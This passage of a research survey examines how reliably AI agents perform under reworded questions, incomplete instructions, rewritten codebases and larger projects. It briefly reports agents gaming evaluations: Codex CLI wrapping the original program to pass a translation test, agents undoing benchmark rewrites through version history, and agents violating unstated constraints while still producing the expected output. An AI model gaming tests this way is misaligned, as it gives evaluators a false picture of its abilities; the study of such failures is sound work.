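Rabanser and colleagues accept this argument for a perfect agent but think it matters little in practice. They compare it to fairness. A classifier that never makes a mistake cannot make more mistakes about one group of people than another, but no one has such a classifier. Agents are still far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as agents improve. Two agents with the same accuracy can still differ in whether they fail the same tasks every time, and consistent failures are easier to study and avoid. An agent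 can also do well on a benchmark's original wording but badly on a slight rewording, and its accuracy on the benchmark would not show this.

They also address the objection that consistency is not always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would score well on consistency but be nearly useless. They reply that users can leave out or reweight the measures that conflict with their purpose. They would require more reliability from agents that act without supervision, since an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a good assistant but poorly suited to working unsupervised.

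The practical importance of the first objection depends on how many successes a user needs in a row. An agent with 98% accuracy has only a 72% chance of getting 16 answers in a row right, assuming its errors are independent.

### From templated arithmetic to families of simple questions

Researchers tested language models on variants of simple questions before they tested agents this way. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 school arithmetic problems into templates and generated new versions with different names and numbers. Accuracy varied between versions and usually fell when the numbers changed. In a separate test, adding an irrelevant remark to the problems lowered accuracy by as much as 65%. They took the results as evidence that models imitate familiar solutions and do not truly reason.

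Critics replied that chance could explain much of the variation between versions, and that some new versions contained larger numbers, which made the arithmetic harder. If a model has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, its score on sets of 100 questions has a standard deviation of 3 points, so chance alone can explain differences of a few points. The irrelevant remark caused a much larger drop, but it also changed the task by requiring the model to ignore a distraction.

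Google DeepMind's more recent test of this kind covers images as well as text. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary questions in 136 families of four. Each family contains a seed question and three versions that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. One question shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

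The models answered in a single turn, without tools or a scaffold, so that failures would come from the model alone. The results therefore cover only one component of an agent and exclude errors that build up over a long run.

The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt. The same five averaged 85.8% on the researchers' strictest measure, family pass^4, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Under this measure, a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on all four attempts, or 16 correct answers in total (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

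The models answered each question six times, so the researchers had to use six samples to estimate the chance that four answers would all be correct. Under the usual counting formula for pass^k, a question with five correct answers out of six scores 5/15, or 1/3. If the family's score is the product of its four questions' scores, one wrong answer among 24 lowers it from 1 to 1/3.

The models' errors must cluster in a small number of families, with most other families answered correctly every time, because independent errors would have produced much worse results. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8% of questions correctly on one attempt. If every answer had the same independent chance of being correct, its family pass^4 would be 0.978^16, or about 70%, but it was 92.4%. For single-attempt scores from 96% to 98%, the same calculation gives 52% to 72%, well below the five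 leaders' average.

This clustering makes the models more useful than the simple calculation suggests, but family pass^4 cannot distinguish a model that is sensitive to the version of a question from one that is equally unreliable on every version. A model that always answers three questions in a family correctly and gets the fourth right half the time has a (1/2)^4 chance, or about 6%, of succeeding on all 16 attempts. A model that gets every question right 84% of the time has about the same chance. Calculating pass^4 for each question would show the difference.

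Astra scored highest of the 18 models on family pass^4, and the weakest scored 18.6%. Kelly and colleagues also measured family pass@4, which credits a model for succeeding at least once in four attempts. The top five models all reached 100% on this measure, so they could solve every family but did not do so consistently. The difference between the two measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points across the models.

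Small differences between the leaders mean little. One family is worth 0.7 points, and if each family counts as a pass or fail, a score of 92.4% has a margin of error of about ±4.5 points. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the researchers calculated their own margins by resampling whole families, which is correct because four versions of one question provide less information than four unrelated questions.

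### How the choice of questions affects the failure rate

In May and June 2026, Kelly and colleagues gave five older models four attempts at each seed question and dropped any question that received 20 correct answers. They wanted to avoid questions that models could already answer reliably, and reviewers also favoured questions on which a failure would look absurd. This selection makes the exam useful for finding weaknesses, but the published failure rates are higher than a random selection of simple questions would give.

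The filter also let in some questions that the five models rarely got wrong. If each answer to a question has a 98% chance of being correct, there is a 33% chance of at least one error in 20 attempts. A question that passed the filter because of such a rare error may be no harder than one the researchers discarded.

According to Faisal, at least three of four human raters answered each final seed question correctly, but the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. The leading models scored higher on a single attempt, although the raters may have made different mistakes from the models.

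About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misperceiving an image. Misjudged positions, directions or paths made up 31% of all errors, and miscounted objects another 23%. Images appear in only 79 of the 136 families (58%), so these mistakes account for a disproportionate share of the errors. More reasoning time helped far less with image questions than with text and symbols. This is the most relevant part of the results for anyone building an agent that works from screenshots, because the agent may misread a screen before it begins to plan.

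### Rewording mixed with distractions and corrections

*Humanity's First Exam* leaves out tools, so it cannot show how rewording and tool faults combine. In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta (2025) varied both in the same experiment. The test had 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, and a program checked the final state of each system. For example, an agent asked to book a meeting had to get it into the calendar, but could take any steps to do so.

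Gupta describes the results as a surface R(k, ε, λ), the probability that an agent succeeds on all k attempts for a given amount of change to the instructions (ε) and a given rate of tool faults (λ). The experiment was small, with two attempts, three levels of change and two fault rates. Unlike separate tests of each factor, it shows whether an agent that copes with rewording and with faults can also cope with both at once.

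At the highest level of change, Gemini 2.0 Flash's success rate fell from 96.9% to 88.1%, equivalent to a fall from 155 to 141 successes in 160 attempts. GPT-4o's rate fell from 95.0% to 88.8%. Gupta interprets the drop as brittleness to paraphrasing, but this level also added irrelevant information and had users correct themselves partway through the task. An agent that books the original time after a correction has failed to update its plan, which is a different weakness from misunderstanding a synonym. We can't tell from these success rates how much each change contributed to the drop.

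In this experiment, unlike in the Princeton study, tool faults lowered success about as much as the changed instructions did. The drop was 7.5 points for ReAct, a scaffold that alternates reasoning with actions, and 10 points for Reflexion, which adds a step where the model reviews its failures. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults, and Reflexion from 35 of 52. The models in this experiment were older, and retrying could not fix some of the faults, such as a tool returning outdated data. The comparison between scaffolds is suggestive at most, because it rests on 20 tasks with two attempts each. The disagreement with Rabanser and colleagues does show that the effect of tool faults depends on the kind of fault and the conditions of the test.

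### Instructions with something missing

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) removes information from the instructions. It adapts 48 command-line and office tasks, each with a complete set of instructions and six incomplete versions. The incomplete versions make the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or absent. In one task, one version replaces a request for an exact line count with a request for a suitable summary, and another names the file but gives no instruction for what to do with it. In a sales task, the incomplete versions omit which data source is authoritative.

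The study ran five models with four scaffolds, three times on every version, for a total of 20,160 runs. The grader checked every run against the original requirements, including those the agent had not seen. It recorded separately whether the agent finished the job and whether it obeyed the constraints, and counted a run as a success only if the agent did both.

Unclear goals reduced completion by 57.2 percentage points compared with the full instructions. Unclear context increased token use the most, by an average of 66,600 tokens per run, possibly because agents had to search through several candidate sources. Unclear constraints reduced completion by only 2.1 points but compliance by 73.0 points. In all three cases, leaving information out reduced success more than making it ambiguous.

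The 73-point drop should not be called brittleness, because an agent that does not know a file is off limits has no reason to avoid it, and the researchers deliberately supplied tools that gave access to protected material. The result does show a practical danger. An agent with incomplete instructions can break a rule while producing the expected file. A completion score would not reflect the violation, and a user who checks only the file would not notice it.

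An agent could also ask for the missing information, but in these experiments it received no reply, so a sensible question could end in a failed run. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run in which the agent asked a question with the same agent's average result on the full instructions. For example, if an agent asks a question in 40% of its runs, fails all of those, and succeeds 80% of the time with the full instructions, answers would add 0.4 × 0.8, or 32 percentage points, to its success rate. This assumes that the user supplies all the missing information and that the agent then performs as well as it would have with the full instructions from the start.

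By this estimate, answering agents' questions would help them complete much of the unfinished work but would prevent few of the constraint violations. An agent can tell when its goal is missing, but it may see no reason to ask about a prohibition it was never given. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested rewritten OSWorld instructions that addressed the same problem by adding details at the start, without the agents having to ask.

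The model and scaffold that worked best together with complete instructions did not always do best when information was missing. Changing the scaffold could raise one model's success rate and lower another's. The scaffold also had more effect than the model on how often an agent asked for clarification and how much it could gain from asking. Developers who want an agent to ask before acting may therefore do better to change the scaffold than the model.

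## The same bug in rewritten code

Researchers can also keep the request the same and rewrite the codebase around the bug without changing how the program behaves, so that the same tests decide success. It is easier to check that the task has stayed the same after a code rewrite than after a paraphrase of the request, because researchers can run the program before and after and compare the results, while they have to use judgement to decide whether a paraphrase keeps its meaning.

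### A rewrite that keeps the bug

Suppose an online shop promises free shipping on orders of 50 euros or more, and a user reports that the shop charged 5 euros for shipping on an order of exactly 50. The fault is in this code:

```python
class Basket:
    def shipping(self):
        if self.total > 50:
            return 0
        else:
            return 5
```

The repair is to replace `>` with `>=`. Before the agent sees the code, a program could rewrite it in three steps:

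1. Rename `Basket` to `Hamper`, here and everywhere else in the codebase.
2. Negate the condition and swap the two branches.
3. Insert a line that stores the words "free shipping", taken from the bug report, in a variable that nothing reads.

```python
class Hamper:
    def shipping(self):
        note = "free shipping"
        if not (self.total > 50):
            return 5
        else:
            return 0
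```

For any given order, both versions charge the same fee, including the wrong fee at 50 euros, and the same one-character change fixes both. The program can also insert the unused line in other files, where a search for "free shipping" would lead the agent away from the bug.

Some rewrites are safe only under conditions set elsewhere in the code. Changing `a + b` to `b + a` makes no difference for numbers but reverses the order of two pieces of text. A Python function can list its own variables, so even an unused variable can affect what the function does. One variant of a codebase may contain thousands of rewrites, so rare exceptions are likely. Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, therefore wrote rules that skip any place where the rewriting program cannot establish that a rewrite is safe.

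Renaming a class creates another problem, because the hidden tests still use the old name. Mahmud and colleagues avoid it by renaming only local variables, which code outside the function cannot reference. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) rename classes, functions and files through a translator between the agent and the codebase. The agent reads and writes `Hamper`, while the code that runs still contains `Basket`, the name the tests use.

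### What differential testing can and cannot establish

Mahmud and colleagues checked their 14 transformations with differential testing, which runs the same tests on two versions of a program and compares the outcomes. They applied each transformation separately, wherever it fitted, to three Python projects with about 43,000 tests in total. Every test gave the same outcome as before.

They also checked each variant before giving it to an agent. The pass-to-pass tests had to pass and the fail-to-pass tests had to fail, just as on the original code. The second condition matters because a faulty rewrite can repair the bug by accident. If a rewrite of the shop's code turned `>` into `>=`, tests with orders of 20 and 80 euros would not reveal the change, but a test with an order of 50 euros would, because it would pass before the agent had done anything.

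These checks are good evidence that the rewritten code is equivalent, but they cannot rule out changes in behaviour that no test covers. If the shop has an untested rule for gift vouchers, a rewrite could break it without failing a test. This would not affect grading, which uses the same tests, but it could mislead an agent that tried the voucher code.

### Random variants of 54 issues

In August 2026, Mahmud and colleagues published VDL (Variant Distribution Language), a small programming language for producing random variants of a codebase. Each run of a VDL program randomly chooses which transformations to apply and where.

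In the experiment, the program picked three of the 14 transformations for each variant. Some resemble ordinary tidying, such as swapping branches or renaming a local variable. Others add clutter, such as code that never runs or an unused method named after something in the issue. The program always changed the files that the reference fix modifies, plus a random share of the rest. It typically rewrote about 7% of the existing source lines and added new ones. The researchers limited how many files could receive planted words, because agents otherwise often noticed the changes and restored the original code from the project's version history.

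They tested four models (Qwen 3.6-27B, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.5) on 28 issues from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-bench Pro. Each model ran in two scaffolds: mini-SWE-agent, which offers only a command line, and OpenCode, which has separate tools for searching and editing and can hand work to subagents. Every agent attempted each original issue 20 times and each of its 20 variants once, for a total of 17,280 runs.

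Using each variant only once may look wasteful, since agents' results change from run to run. But for a fixed number of runs, it gives the most precise estimate of the average success rate. If R is the total number of runs on one issue's variants and K is the number of runs per variant, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{K\sigma^2 + \nu}{R},$$

where σ² measures how much the true success rate differs between variants and ν is the average variance of repeated runs on one variant. Suppose an agent always succeeds on half of the variants and succeeds half the time on the others, so that σ² = 0.0625 and ν = 0.125. With 20 variants run once each, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. With four variants run five times each, it is about 15 points. The drawback of single runs is that they can't show whether a few variants always defeat the agent or all of them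 make it slightly less reliable.

Success rates fell in 13 of the 16 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, by 2.1 points on average across all 16. The largest drop was 6.7 points, for Claude Opus 4.5 with mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Pro. Six drops were statistically significant, whereas chance alone would produce about one significant result in 16 comparisons. These significance results rely on approximate intervals that may be somewhat too narrow. A stricter bound that holds for any number of runs has a margin of 7 to 8 points, which is larger than any of the drops.

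The researchers chose issues that Claude Opus 4.5 could solve, and agents succeeded on about 76% to 89% of the original runs, depending on the scaffold and benchmark. This choice did not cause the drop, because the researchers measured the success rate on the originals again with 20 new runs. But the experiment provides little evidence about issues at the edge of an agent's ability.

### A few large losses and an unstable ranking

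Three issues accounted for about two thirds of the 6.7-point drop. On the other 23, the average drop was about 2.5 points. Mahmud and colleagues also found large gains. For example, MiniMax M2.5 with OpenCode did 55 points better on variants of one issue from Seaborn, a charting library.

Most results for single issues are too noisy to interpret. With 20 runs on each side, a difference had to be at least about 25 points to be significant, and only 14 of the 432 combinations of issue and agent showed a significant difference. The experiment provides better evidence of a small average effect than of which issues are brittle.

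The models' robustness ranking changed with the scaffold. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen lost 0.2 points with mini-SWE-agent, the smallest drop of the four models, but 5.2 points with OpenCode, the largest. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 had the largest drop in the study with mini-SWE-agent but the smallest of the four models with OpenCode. Mahmud and colleagues conclude that robustness is a property of the combination of model, scaffold and codebase.

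Some of this reordering may be chance. If an agent had an 85% chance of success on each of the 28 Verified issues, the measured drop would have a standard deviation of about 2 points even if rewriting had no effect. Many of the models' drops differ by no more than that. The practical advice still holds, because a ranking this unstable is a poor basis for choosing a model to use in another scaffold. The ranking by success rate, by contrast, hardly changed, so an ordinary leaderboard would not have revealed the effect of rewriting.

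Rewriting the code raised costs more consistently than it lowered success. Among successful runs on SWE-bench Verified, token costs rose for all eight agents, by up to 23.0%, while the number of steps rose by at most 9.9%. Most agents read more text at each step. Claude Opus 4.5 with mini-SWE-agent took about 20% fewer steps but wrote more than twice as much in each, so its cost still rose by 4%. On SWE-bench Pro, rewriting raised costs for all four models with OpenCode but barely changed them with mini-SWE-agent.

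The researchers read 20 runs closely to see how the rewrites caused trouble. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for a word from the issue and was misled by planted strings that contained it. In another, Kimi K2.5 saw a test fail, blamed a harmless piece of rewritten text and submitted its own incorrect repair. MiniMax M2.5 found the rewrites in the version history and undid them all before making its final changes. Runs in which an agent undoes the rewrites no longer test whether it can work with rewritten code, so they may make the average drop look smaller.

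### Renaming a whole codebase

Chen and colleagues' framework, SchrodingerRepo (September 2026), makes more visible changes. It has four levels:

- Level 1 rewords the issue while keeping its requirements.
- Level 2 renames the project's own classes, functions, variables and files.
- Level 3 changes the order of definitions within a file.
- Level 4 rewrites the code near the fix in a different form.

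The translator renames things consistently across the codebase. In Django, for example, if `QuerySet` becomes `LedgerSuite`, other names containing "Query" also use "Ledger". The translator makes the same changes to the issue, so a search for a name mentioned there still works. It leaves names from outside libraries unchanged.

Chen and colleagues tested three models on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified with mini-SWE-agent. They made three differently rewritten versions of each task and averaged the results:

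| Change | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6% | 46.8% | 72.8% |
| Issue reworded | 44.6% | 46.8% | 70.8% |
| Names changed | 37.2% | 40.4% | 66.8% |
| Definitions reordered | 43.0% | 43.4% | 72.0% |
| Code near the fix rewritten | 43.4% | 44.6% | 70.0% |
| All four | 36.2% | 35.6% | 66.8% |

Renaming alone caused nearly all of the performance loss for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and more than half for GPT-5.4-mini. This may be partly because renaming covered the whole codebase, while reordering and rewriting affected only the files or code regions involved in the reference fix.

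A fourth model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, fell 14.4 points, from 56.7% to 42.3%, the largest drop the study reported. The researchers tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence that models had seen them in training, so its drop isn't directly comparable with the other three.

With all four changes, the average number of actions rose by 62% for GPT-5.1, 76% for GPT-5.4-mini and 116% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Chen and colleagues sorted the extra actions by purpose for the latter two models. Between 82% and 84% were for exploring the codebase, including searching, reading files and running small experiments, and the rest were for editing and testing.

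One Django issue shows what this extra exploration looked like. Django creates a display method for certain fields, and it was overwriting a method of the same name that a user had written. In the original code, the agent searched for the method's name in a folder where it expected to find it, and quickly found the fault. In the renamed code, it listed directories, searched through source and test files, and built a small example to confirm what the renamed method did. It eventually submitted the same repair, but took 217 actions instead of 37, so it would have failed under a limit of 100 actions.

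### Dependence on names or memory of the project

Two things could explain these drops. An agent may depend on surface form, finding its way around any codebase by matching words in the issue to names and strings in the code. Or the model may remember popular projects such as Django from its training data, and lose the benefit when the names change. Rewriting unfamiliar code should also hurt agents if they depend on surface form, but should do much less damage if the cause is memory.

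Chen and colleagues tested this with 110 issues created after the release of GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with the original code and with all four changes. The changes raised its average number of actions by 8%, from 15.8 to 17.1, compared with a 76% rise on SWE-bench Verified. Input tokens rose by 22% and output tokens by 16%. The researchers conclude that the changes do not make the tasks harder, and that agents had benefited from familiar names on the older benchmark.

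The unchanged success rate is weak evidence, because the control used one model and a small set of difficult issues. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4-mini lost about 24% of its successes. The same proportional loss in the control would have been only four or five issues, which chance could hide. The much smaller rise in actions is more informative, but it could also have occurred because the newer issues already required more exploration in their original form, leaving the agent fewer shortcuts to lose. A new issue can also come from an old project that the model knows well. Costs did rise more in long-established, widely used projects, as the memory explanation predicts.

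Other evidence shows directly that models have memorized parts of SWE-bench. In February 2026, OpenAI used one model to question three others about the tasks. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the description and the fix for one Django task when given only its identifier. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled the file and function from another fix and quoted a comment from it word for word. GPT-5.2 solved a task whose tests required a parameter that the issue did not mention, and its reasoning included the Django version that introduced the parameter.

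Chen and colleagues tested whether models remembered the tasks in all of SWE-bench Verified. They revealed each issue to a model piece by piece, gave it no access to the code, and had people check whether its answers contained details it had not been shown. Every model they checked showed clear signs of memory on more than 65% of the tasks. On more than 18%, the model recalled parts of the actual fix or its tests.

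A 2025 study by Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, also found signs of memorization. According to *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), models in that study identified the right file path for up to 76% of SWE-bench issues, and up to 53% outside the benchmark. The second figure suggests that much of this success does not depend on having seen the benchmark. An issue often names the broken feature, and developers tend to name files after features.

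A model that remembers a task may not have needed that memory to solve it. *BenchChecker* (2026) estimates the effect of memory on scores by removing tasks that show signs of contamination (the model may have seen them in training). The ten leading entries on SWE-bench Verified lost up to 11.8% of their success rate. All ten lost more than 20% on tasks estimated to take a person one to four hours, compared with less than 10% on shorter ones. This could mean that models rely more on memory for harder bugs, though the removed tasks may also have been easier for other reasons.

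Results on public code do not always show these signs of memorisation. *DDBench* (2026), which uses published bugs in distributed systems, found no link between success and how recent a bug was or how popular its project was. Of 204 successful repairs, 44 shared no lines with the developers' fix. These results make memorisation less likely on those bugs but do not rule it out, because a model can remember a fix and write it differently.

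Mahmud and colleagues' results fit the explanation that agents depend on the code's surface form better than the explanation that they remember it. Success fell even though the variants kept all the class and file names that a model might remember. The average drop was also no smaller on SWE-bench Pro, where OpenAI found far fewer signs of contamination, than on SWE-bench Verified: 1.9 points on Pro and 1.3 on Verified with mini-SWE-agent, and 3.7 and 1.7 with OpenCode. If memory were the main cause, rewriting should have reduced success less on Pro, although Pro's larger tasks could have offset the difference.

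Renaming also removes useful information. A developer who has never seen Django could guess that a `QuerySet` holds the results of a database query, but `LedgerSuite` gives no such hint. Losing that hint would slow down a person too, so some of the drop does not indicate brittleness. To measure how much of the drop is due to memory, researchers would need to apply the same renaming to public and private codebases with issues of similar difficulty.

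There is direct evidence that planted words can mislead agents and that models remember many SWE-bench tasks. Memorization probably explains some of the drop after renaming, but the control is too small to show how much.

### Why the drops differ in size

*RepoMirage* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found still larger drops on SWE-bench Verified after rewriting the code without changing its behaviour. The rewrites replaced direct links between files with chains of four intermediate files, renamed the file containing the bug, placed similar-looking decoys nearby, and moved constant values into separate data files. Average success across eight models fell from 66.8% to 49.8%.

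| Study | What the rewrite changed | Average drop | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahmud and colleagues | Scattered lines, with class and file names intact | 2.1 points | 6.7 points |
| Chen and colleagues, three models on all 500 tasks | Names throughout, plus order, code near the fix and issue wording | 8.5 points | 11.2 points |
| Li and colleagues | Links between files, location of the bug and of constant values | 17.0 points | 26.6 points |

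The studies used different models and issues, so the table ranks the rewrites only roughly. But the drops are larger where the rewrites make the relevant code harder to find. After random local changes, an agent can still go straight to the right file. After renaming, it has to work out what the new names mean, and in RepoMirage it also has to follow a chain of files and tell the real one from its decoys. The average number of files agents opened rose from 4.8 to 13.2.

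Li and colleagues intended this extra work. They had noticed that GPT-5 opened only one file in 53.8% of the issues it solved, and wanted to test whether agents could connect information from several files. Their result is good evidence that agents are weak at this, but it is less clearly evidence of brittleness, because a person would also need longer to find the bug in the altered codebase, even though the program's behaviour is unchanged.

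Results from edits that change the code's behaviour need yet another interpretation. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user inserted code that conflicted with the repair while the agent was working. Success fell by 7.7 points on average across nine models, close to the average drop in SchrodingerRepo. But here the agent had to notice and correct a real error, and the size of the drop alone would not distinguish failure to do so from sensitivity to names.

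### Formal bug reports as short requests

SWE-bench issues are also unusual in a way that rewriting the code does not address. Many are long, structured reports with steps to reproduce the bug, while a user of a coding agent might just write "this crashes on empty input". *Saving SWE-Bench* (Garg, Steenhoek and Huang, 2025) used patterns from real developers' conversations to turn benchmark issues into requests of this kind. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) points out that this method changes several features of an issue at once, so it is hard to tell which one causes a drop in success.

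Kim and colleagues tested the idea behind the earlier experiment in a different, more controlled way. They first compared 718 real requests with the issues in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. They found that 88% of the real requests stated only the problem, sometimes with minor details such as a date or link, compared with 7% of the benchmark issues. They then split 381 issues into parts so they could change the style or remove one kind of information at a time.

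All seven models solved fewer issues when they received requests as sparse as the real ones. Their scores fell by an average of 6.4 points, with drops of 9.1 on bug fixes and 3.7 on requests for new features. The ranking also changed, with MiMo V2.5 Pro rising from fourth to second and overtaking Qwen3.7 Plus, which cost about two and a half times as much per task.

The style of a request alone had little effect. Across the four models in the detailed comparison, rewriting complete bug reports in a casual tone changed the success rate by an average of 0.0 points. For feature requests, the success rate fell by an average of 1.8 points, and none of the individual differences was significant. SchrodingerRepo found similar results: rewording the issue made no difference to two models and lowered the third's success rate by 2 points. Agents on general and customer-service tasks were often more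 sensitive to paraphrases. Coding agents may be less sensitive because they can check their reading of a request against the code.

The most useful information in a bug report was a description of what the program should do instead. Removing it lowered success by 8.0 points on average, and the drop was significant for all four models. Steps to reproduce the bug and details of the user's computer did not consistently help. In the shop example, "a 50-euro order was charged for shipping" does not show whether the limit should be 50, 49 or something else. Adding "orders of 50 euros or more should ship free" makes the limit clear.

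## Codebase size

An agent that repairs bugs well in a small program may do worse in a large one, but "larger" can mean several things. Suppose the online shop with the free-shipping bug grows. It could become harder for an agent to work on in four ways:

- There is more code to search. The company adds its warehouse and payroll software to the same codebase, but the bug is still one wrong character in one line.
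- The change is larger. The company starts selling in dollars, so the agent has to update every part of the shop that assumes prices are in euros.
- The chains of dependency are longer. A settings file holds the 50-euro limit, a discount module lowers it for regular customers, and a third file compares it with the order. The agent has to combine all three to predict the shipping fee.
- The code is less public or less documented. The model never saw the shop's code in training, and nobody has written down how its parts fit together.

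Large projects often have several of these features at once. A comparison of small and large projects may therefore measure the effect of any mixture of them, and the result is only useful to someone whose own tasks gain the same mixture as they grow.

### Translating whole programs

*RepoMod-Bench* (Li, Ahmed and colleagues, February 2026) found that agents' scores fell steeply as codebases grew. Agents translated 21 open-source programs from one programming language into another. Each agent received the full source code, an empty folder for the translation and up to four hours. Hidden tests then checked the translated program through typed commands or web requests, so the same tests worked in any language. The score was the share of tests that passed, whereas SWE-bench gives no credit unless every test passes.

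The researchers tested two models from late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Each model translated every program once in its developer's own scaffold (Claude Code or Codex CLI) and once in OpenCode. On average, the agents passed 91.3% of the tests on programs below 10,000 lines and 15.3% on programs of about 50,000 lines or more. Splitting the largest programs into two groups shows that most of the decline came before 50,000 lines:

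| Lines in the original program | Programs | Average share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| 14 to 2,500 | 3 | 91.3% |
| 10,100 to 22,400 | 6 | 66.9% |
| 50,000 to 61,700 | 4 | 19.7% |
| 117,000 to 211,000 | 8 | 13.1% |

The programs in the last row are about three times as long as those in the row above, but the agents' score was less than 7 points lower.

The work in this test grows with the size of the program because the agent has to reproduce every feature. Translating the shop's program means rewriting all of its code, whereas fixing its shipping bug takes one edit no matter how much other software the company owns. An agent that stopped after writing 5,000 lines could finish a 2,500-line program but would cover only about a tenth of a 50,000-line one, even if everything it wrote was correct.

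Agents stopped early. Codex CLI wrote 1,059 lines to replace Hugo, a 122,000-line website generator, and 773 lines to replace a 162,000-line code formatter. Taskwarrior, a to-do list program, has at least 52 commands, and agents typically implemented 10 to 12 of them. They were probably not short of time, since the average run took 16 to 39 minutes, depending on the agent.

Li, Ahmed and colleagues conclude that agents struggle to keep a coherent understanding of thousands of interdependent files. Much of the decline may have a simpler explanation, because the short translations suggest that the agents did not attempt most of the work. A preliminary test fits this explanation. Before the researchers banned shortcuts, Codex CLI scored 99.5% on an earlier set of ten programs. For five of them, it wrote a wrapper that ran the original program, which takes about as much effort for a large program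 as for a small one.

The large programs were also different kinds of programs. The largest was a calculator that needs a symbolic mathematics engine, and no agent wrote more than a basic arithmetic evaluator for it. Among the mid-sized programs, single bugs caused some of the lowest scores. Claude Opus 4.5 in OpenCode translated a tool that counts lines of code, but an off-by-one error made 96% of the tests fail. Its translation of another program scored 0.5% because a syntax error stopped the program from loading. GPT-5.2 in the same scaffold scored 99.5% on that program. Each agent attempted each program only once, so it is unknown whether such failures would happen again.

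### More code to search

*VEX-BENCH* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, 2026) came closer to varying only the amount of code to search. Automatic scanners warn developers when an outside library used in their software has a known security flaw. Many of these warnings are false alarms, because the project never uses the faulty part of the library or its settings block the attack. The researchers asked agents to judge whether 75 warnings in 35 real projects were genuine, using the project's code and the web. Security experts had decided that 22 were.

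The projects ranged from about 10,000 to 4 million lines. A larger project does not necessarily require more work in this test, because the agent only has to find the few places that use the library and judge whether an attacker could exploit them.

The researchers sorted the cases by project size and scored overlapping groups of 25 using F1, which combines the share of genuine threats an agent caught with the share of its alarms that were correct. An agent that called every project safe would score zero. In the groups with the largest projects, around 1.9 million lines, GPT-5.5 scored 85.0% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 84.5%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 83.2% in the group with the smallest projects, around 44,000 lines, to 71.0% in the group with the largest.

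DeepSeek's decline could be due to chance. A group of 25 cases contains about seven genuine threats. An agent that catches six of them and raises one false alarm has an F1 of 86%, and missing one more threat lowers it to 77%. DeepSeek's results also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 11.9 points over three runs of the full test.

The two stronger models' high scores on large projects are better evidence that an agent can do well even when it has more code to search. The Java projects were typically about six times as large as the Go projects, so the effects of size and programming language are hard to separate. Size may have affected the agents' explanations more than their verdicts. When an agent called a project safe, it had to choose a reason, for example that the program never reaches the faulty function. Scores that took these reasons into account were lower and less stable,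 especially in large projects.

Agents can cope with large codebases because they read very little of them. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) reports that agents saw the names of about 50 files per task in the output of their own commands, roughly 1% of the codebase, and opened 6.5 files. Almost half of the tasks came from Django, which models know well, so agents may need to look more widely in unfamiliar projects.

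More code can make a search less useful. In a shop's codebase, a search for "shipping" might lead to the bug. Once the company adds its warehouse software, the same search might exceed SWE-agent's limit of 50 matches.

Finding the right files is also only part of solving a task. *Scrouting* (2026) describes a system in which a small model searches the codebase before a coding agent starts work. On 266 tasks from three projects, the small model found 57.5% of the files in the reference fix when the system solved the task and 55.2% when it did not. The difference may be small because the coding agent can find missing files itself, or because most failures happen after the agent has the right files.

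The cleanest experiment would add irrelevant code to a codebase, leave the bug and its tests unchanged, and compare an agent's success before and after. A literature search found no such experiment. For a fair test, the added code would have to look like it belonged and share some vocabulary with the bug report, since an agent could easily ignore a folder of obviously unrelated files.

### Combining information from many places

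Even a small part of a codebase can be hard for an agent to understand if its behavior depends on many other parts. Li, Su and Lyu (2026), in *From Laboratory to Real-World Applications*, tested this with 2,492 questions about seven Python projects. They took tests from each project, hid an expected value and asked an agent to work it out by reading the code. For example, a test might check how many items remain in a temporary store after a series of operations, and the agent would have to supply the number.

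For each question, the researchers traced the program's execution backwards from the hidden value. They measured how much code affected the value, how many steps changed the program's state, and how many independent inputs combined to produce it. These measures exclude code that has no effect on the answer, so they separate dependency from total size.

Accuracy fell as each of the three measures rose, and the number of inputs had the strongest effect. With more than 20 inputs, every model except Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered fewer than 40% of the questions correctly. Once the researchers controlled for the other two measures, only the number of inputs was still significantly related to accuracy.

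One question involving NetworkX, a library for analysing networks, asked for all paths of at most two steps between certain points. The agent reconstructed the network correctly but ignored the limit and also listed paths of three and four steps. In the other failure the researchers describe in detail, the agent also used most of the relevant information but left out one operation.

The correlation between the number of inputs and accuracy was weak but consistent across models, ranging from −0.16 to −0.23, so the number of inputs accounts for at most about 5% of the variation in results. Differences between projects were larger. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered 83% of the questions about toolz, a library of small data-processing functions, but 51% of those about SymPy.

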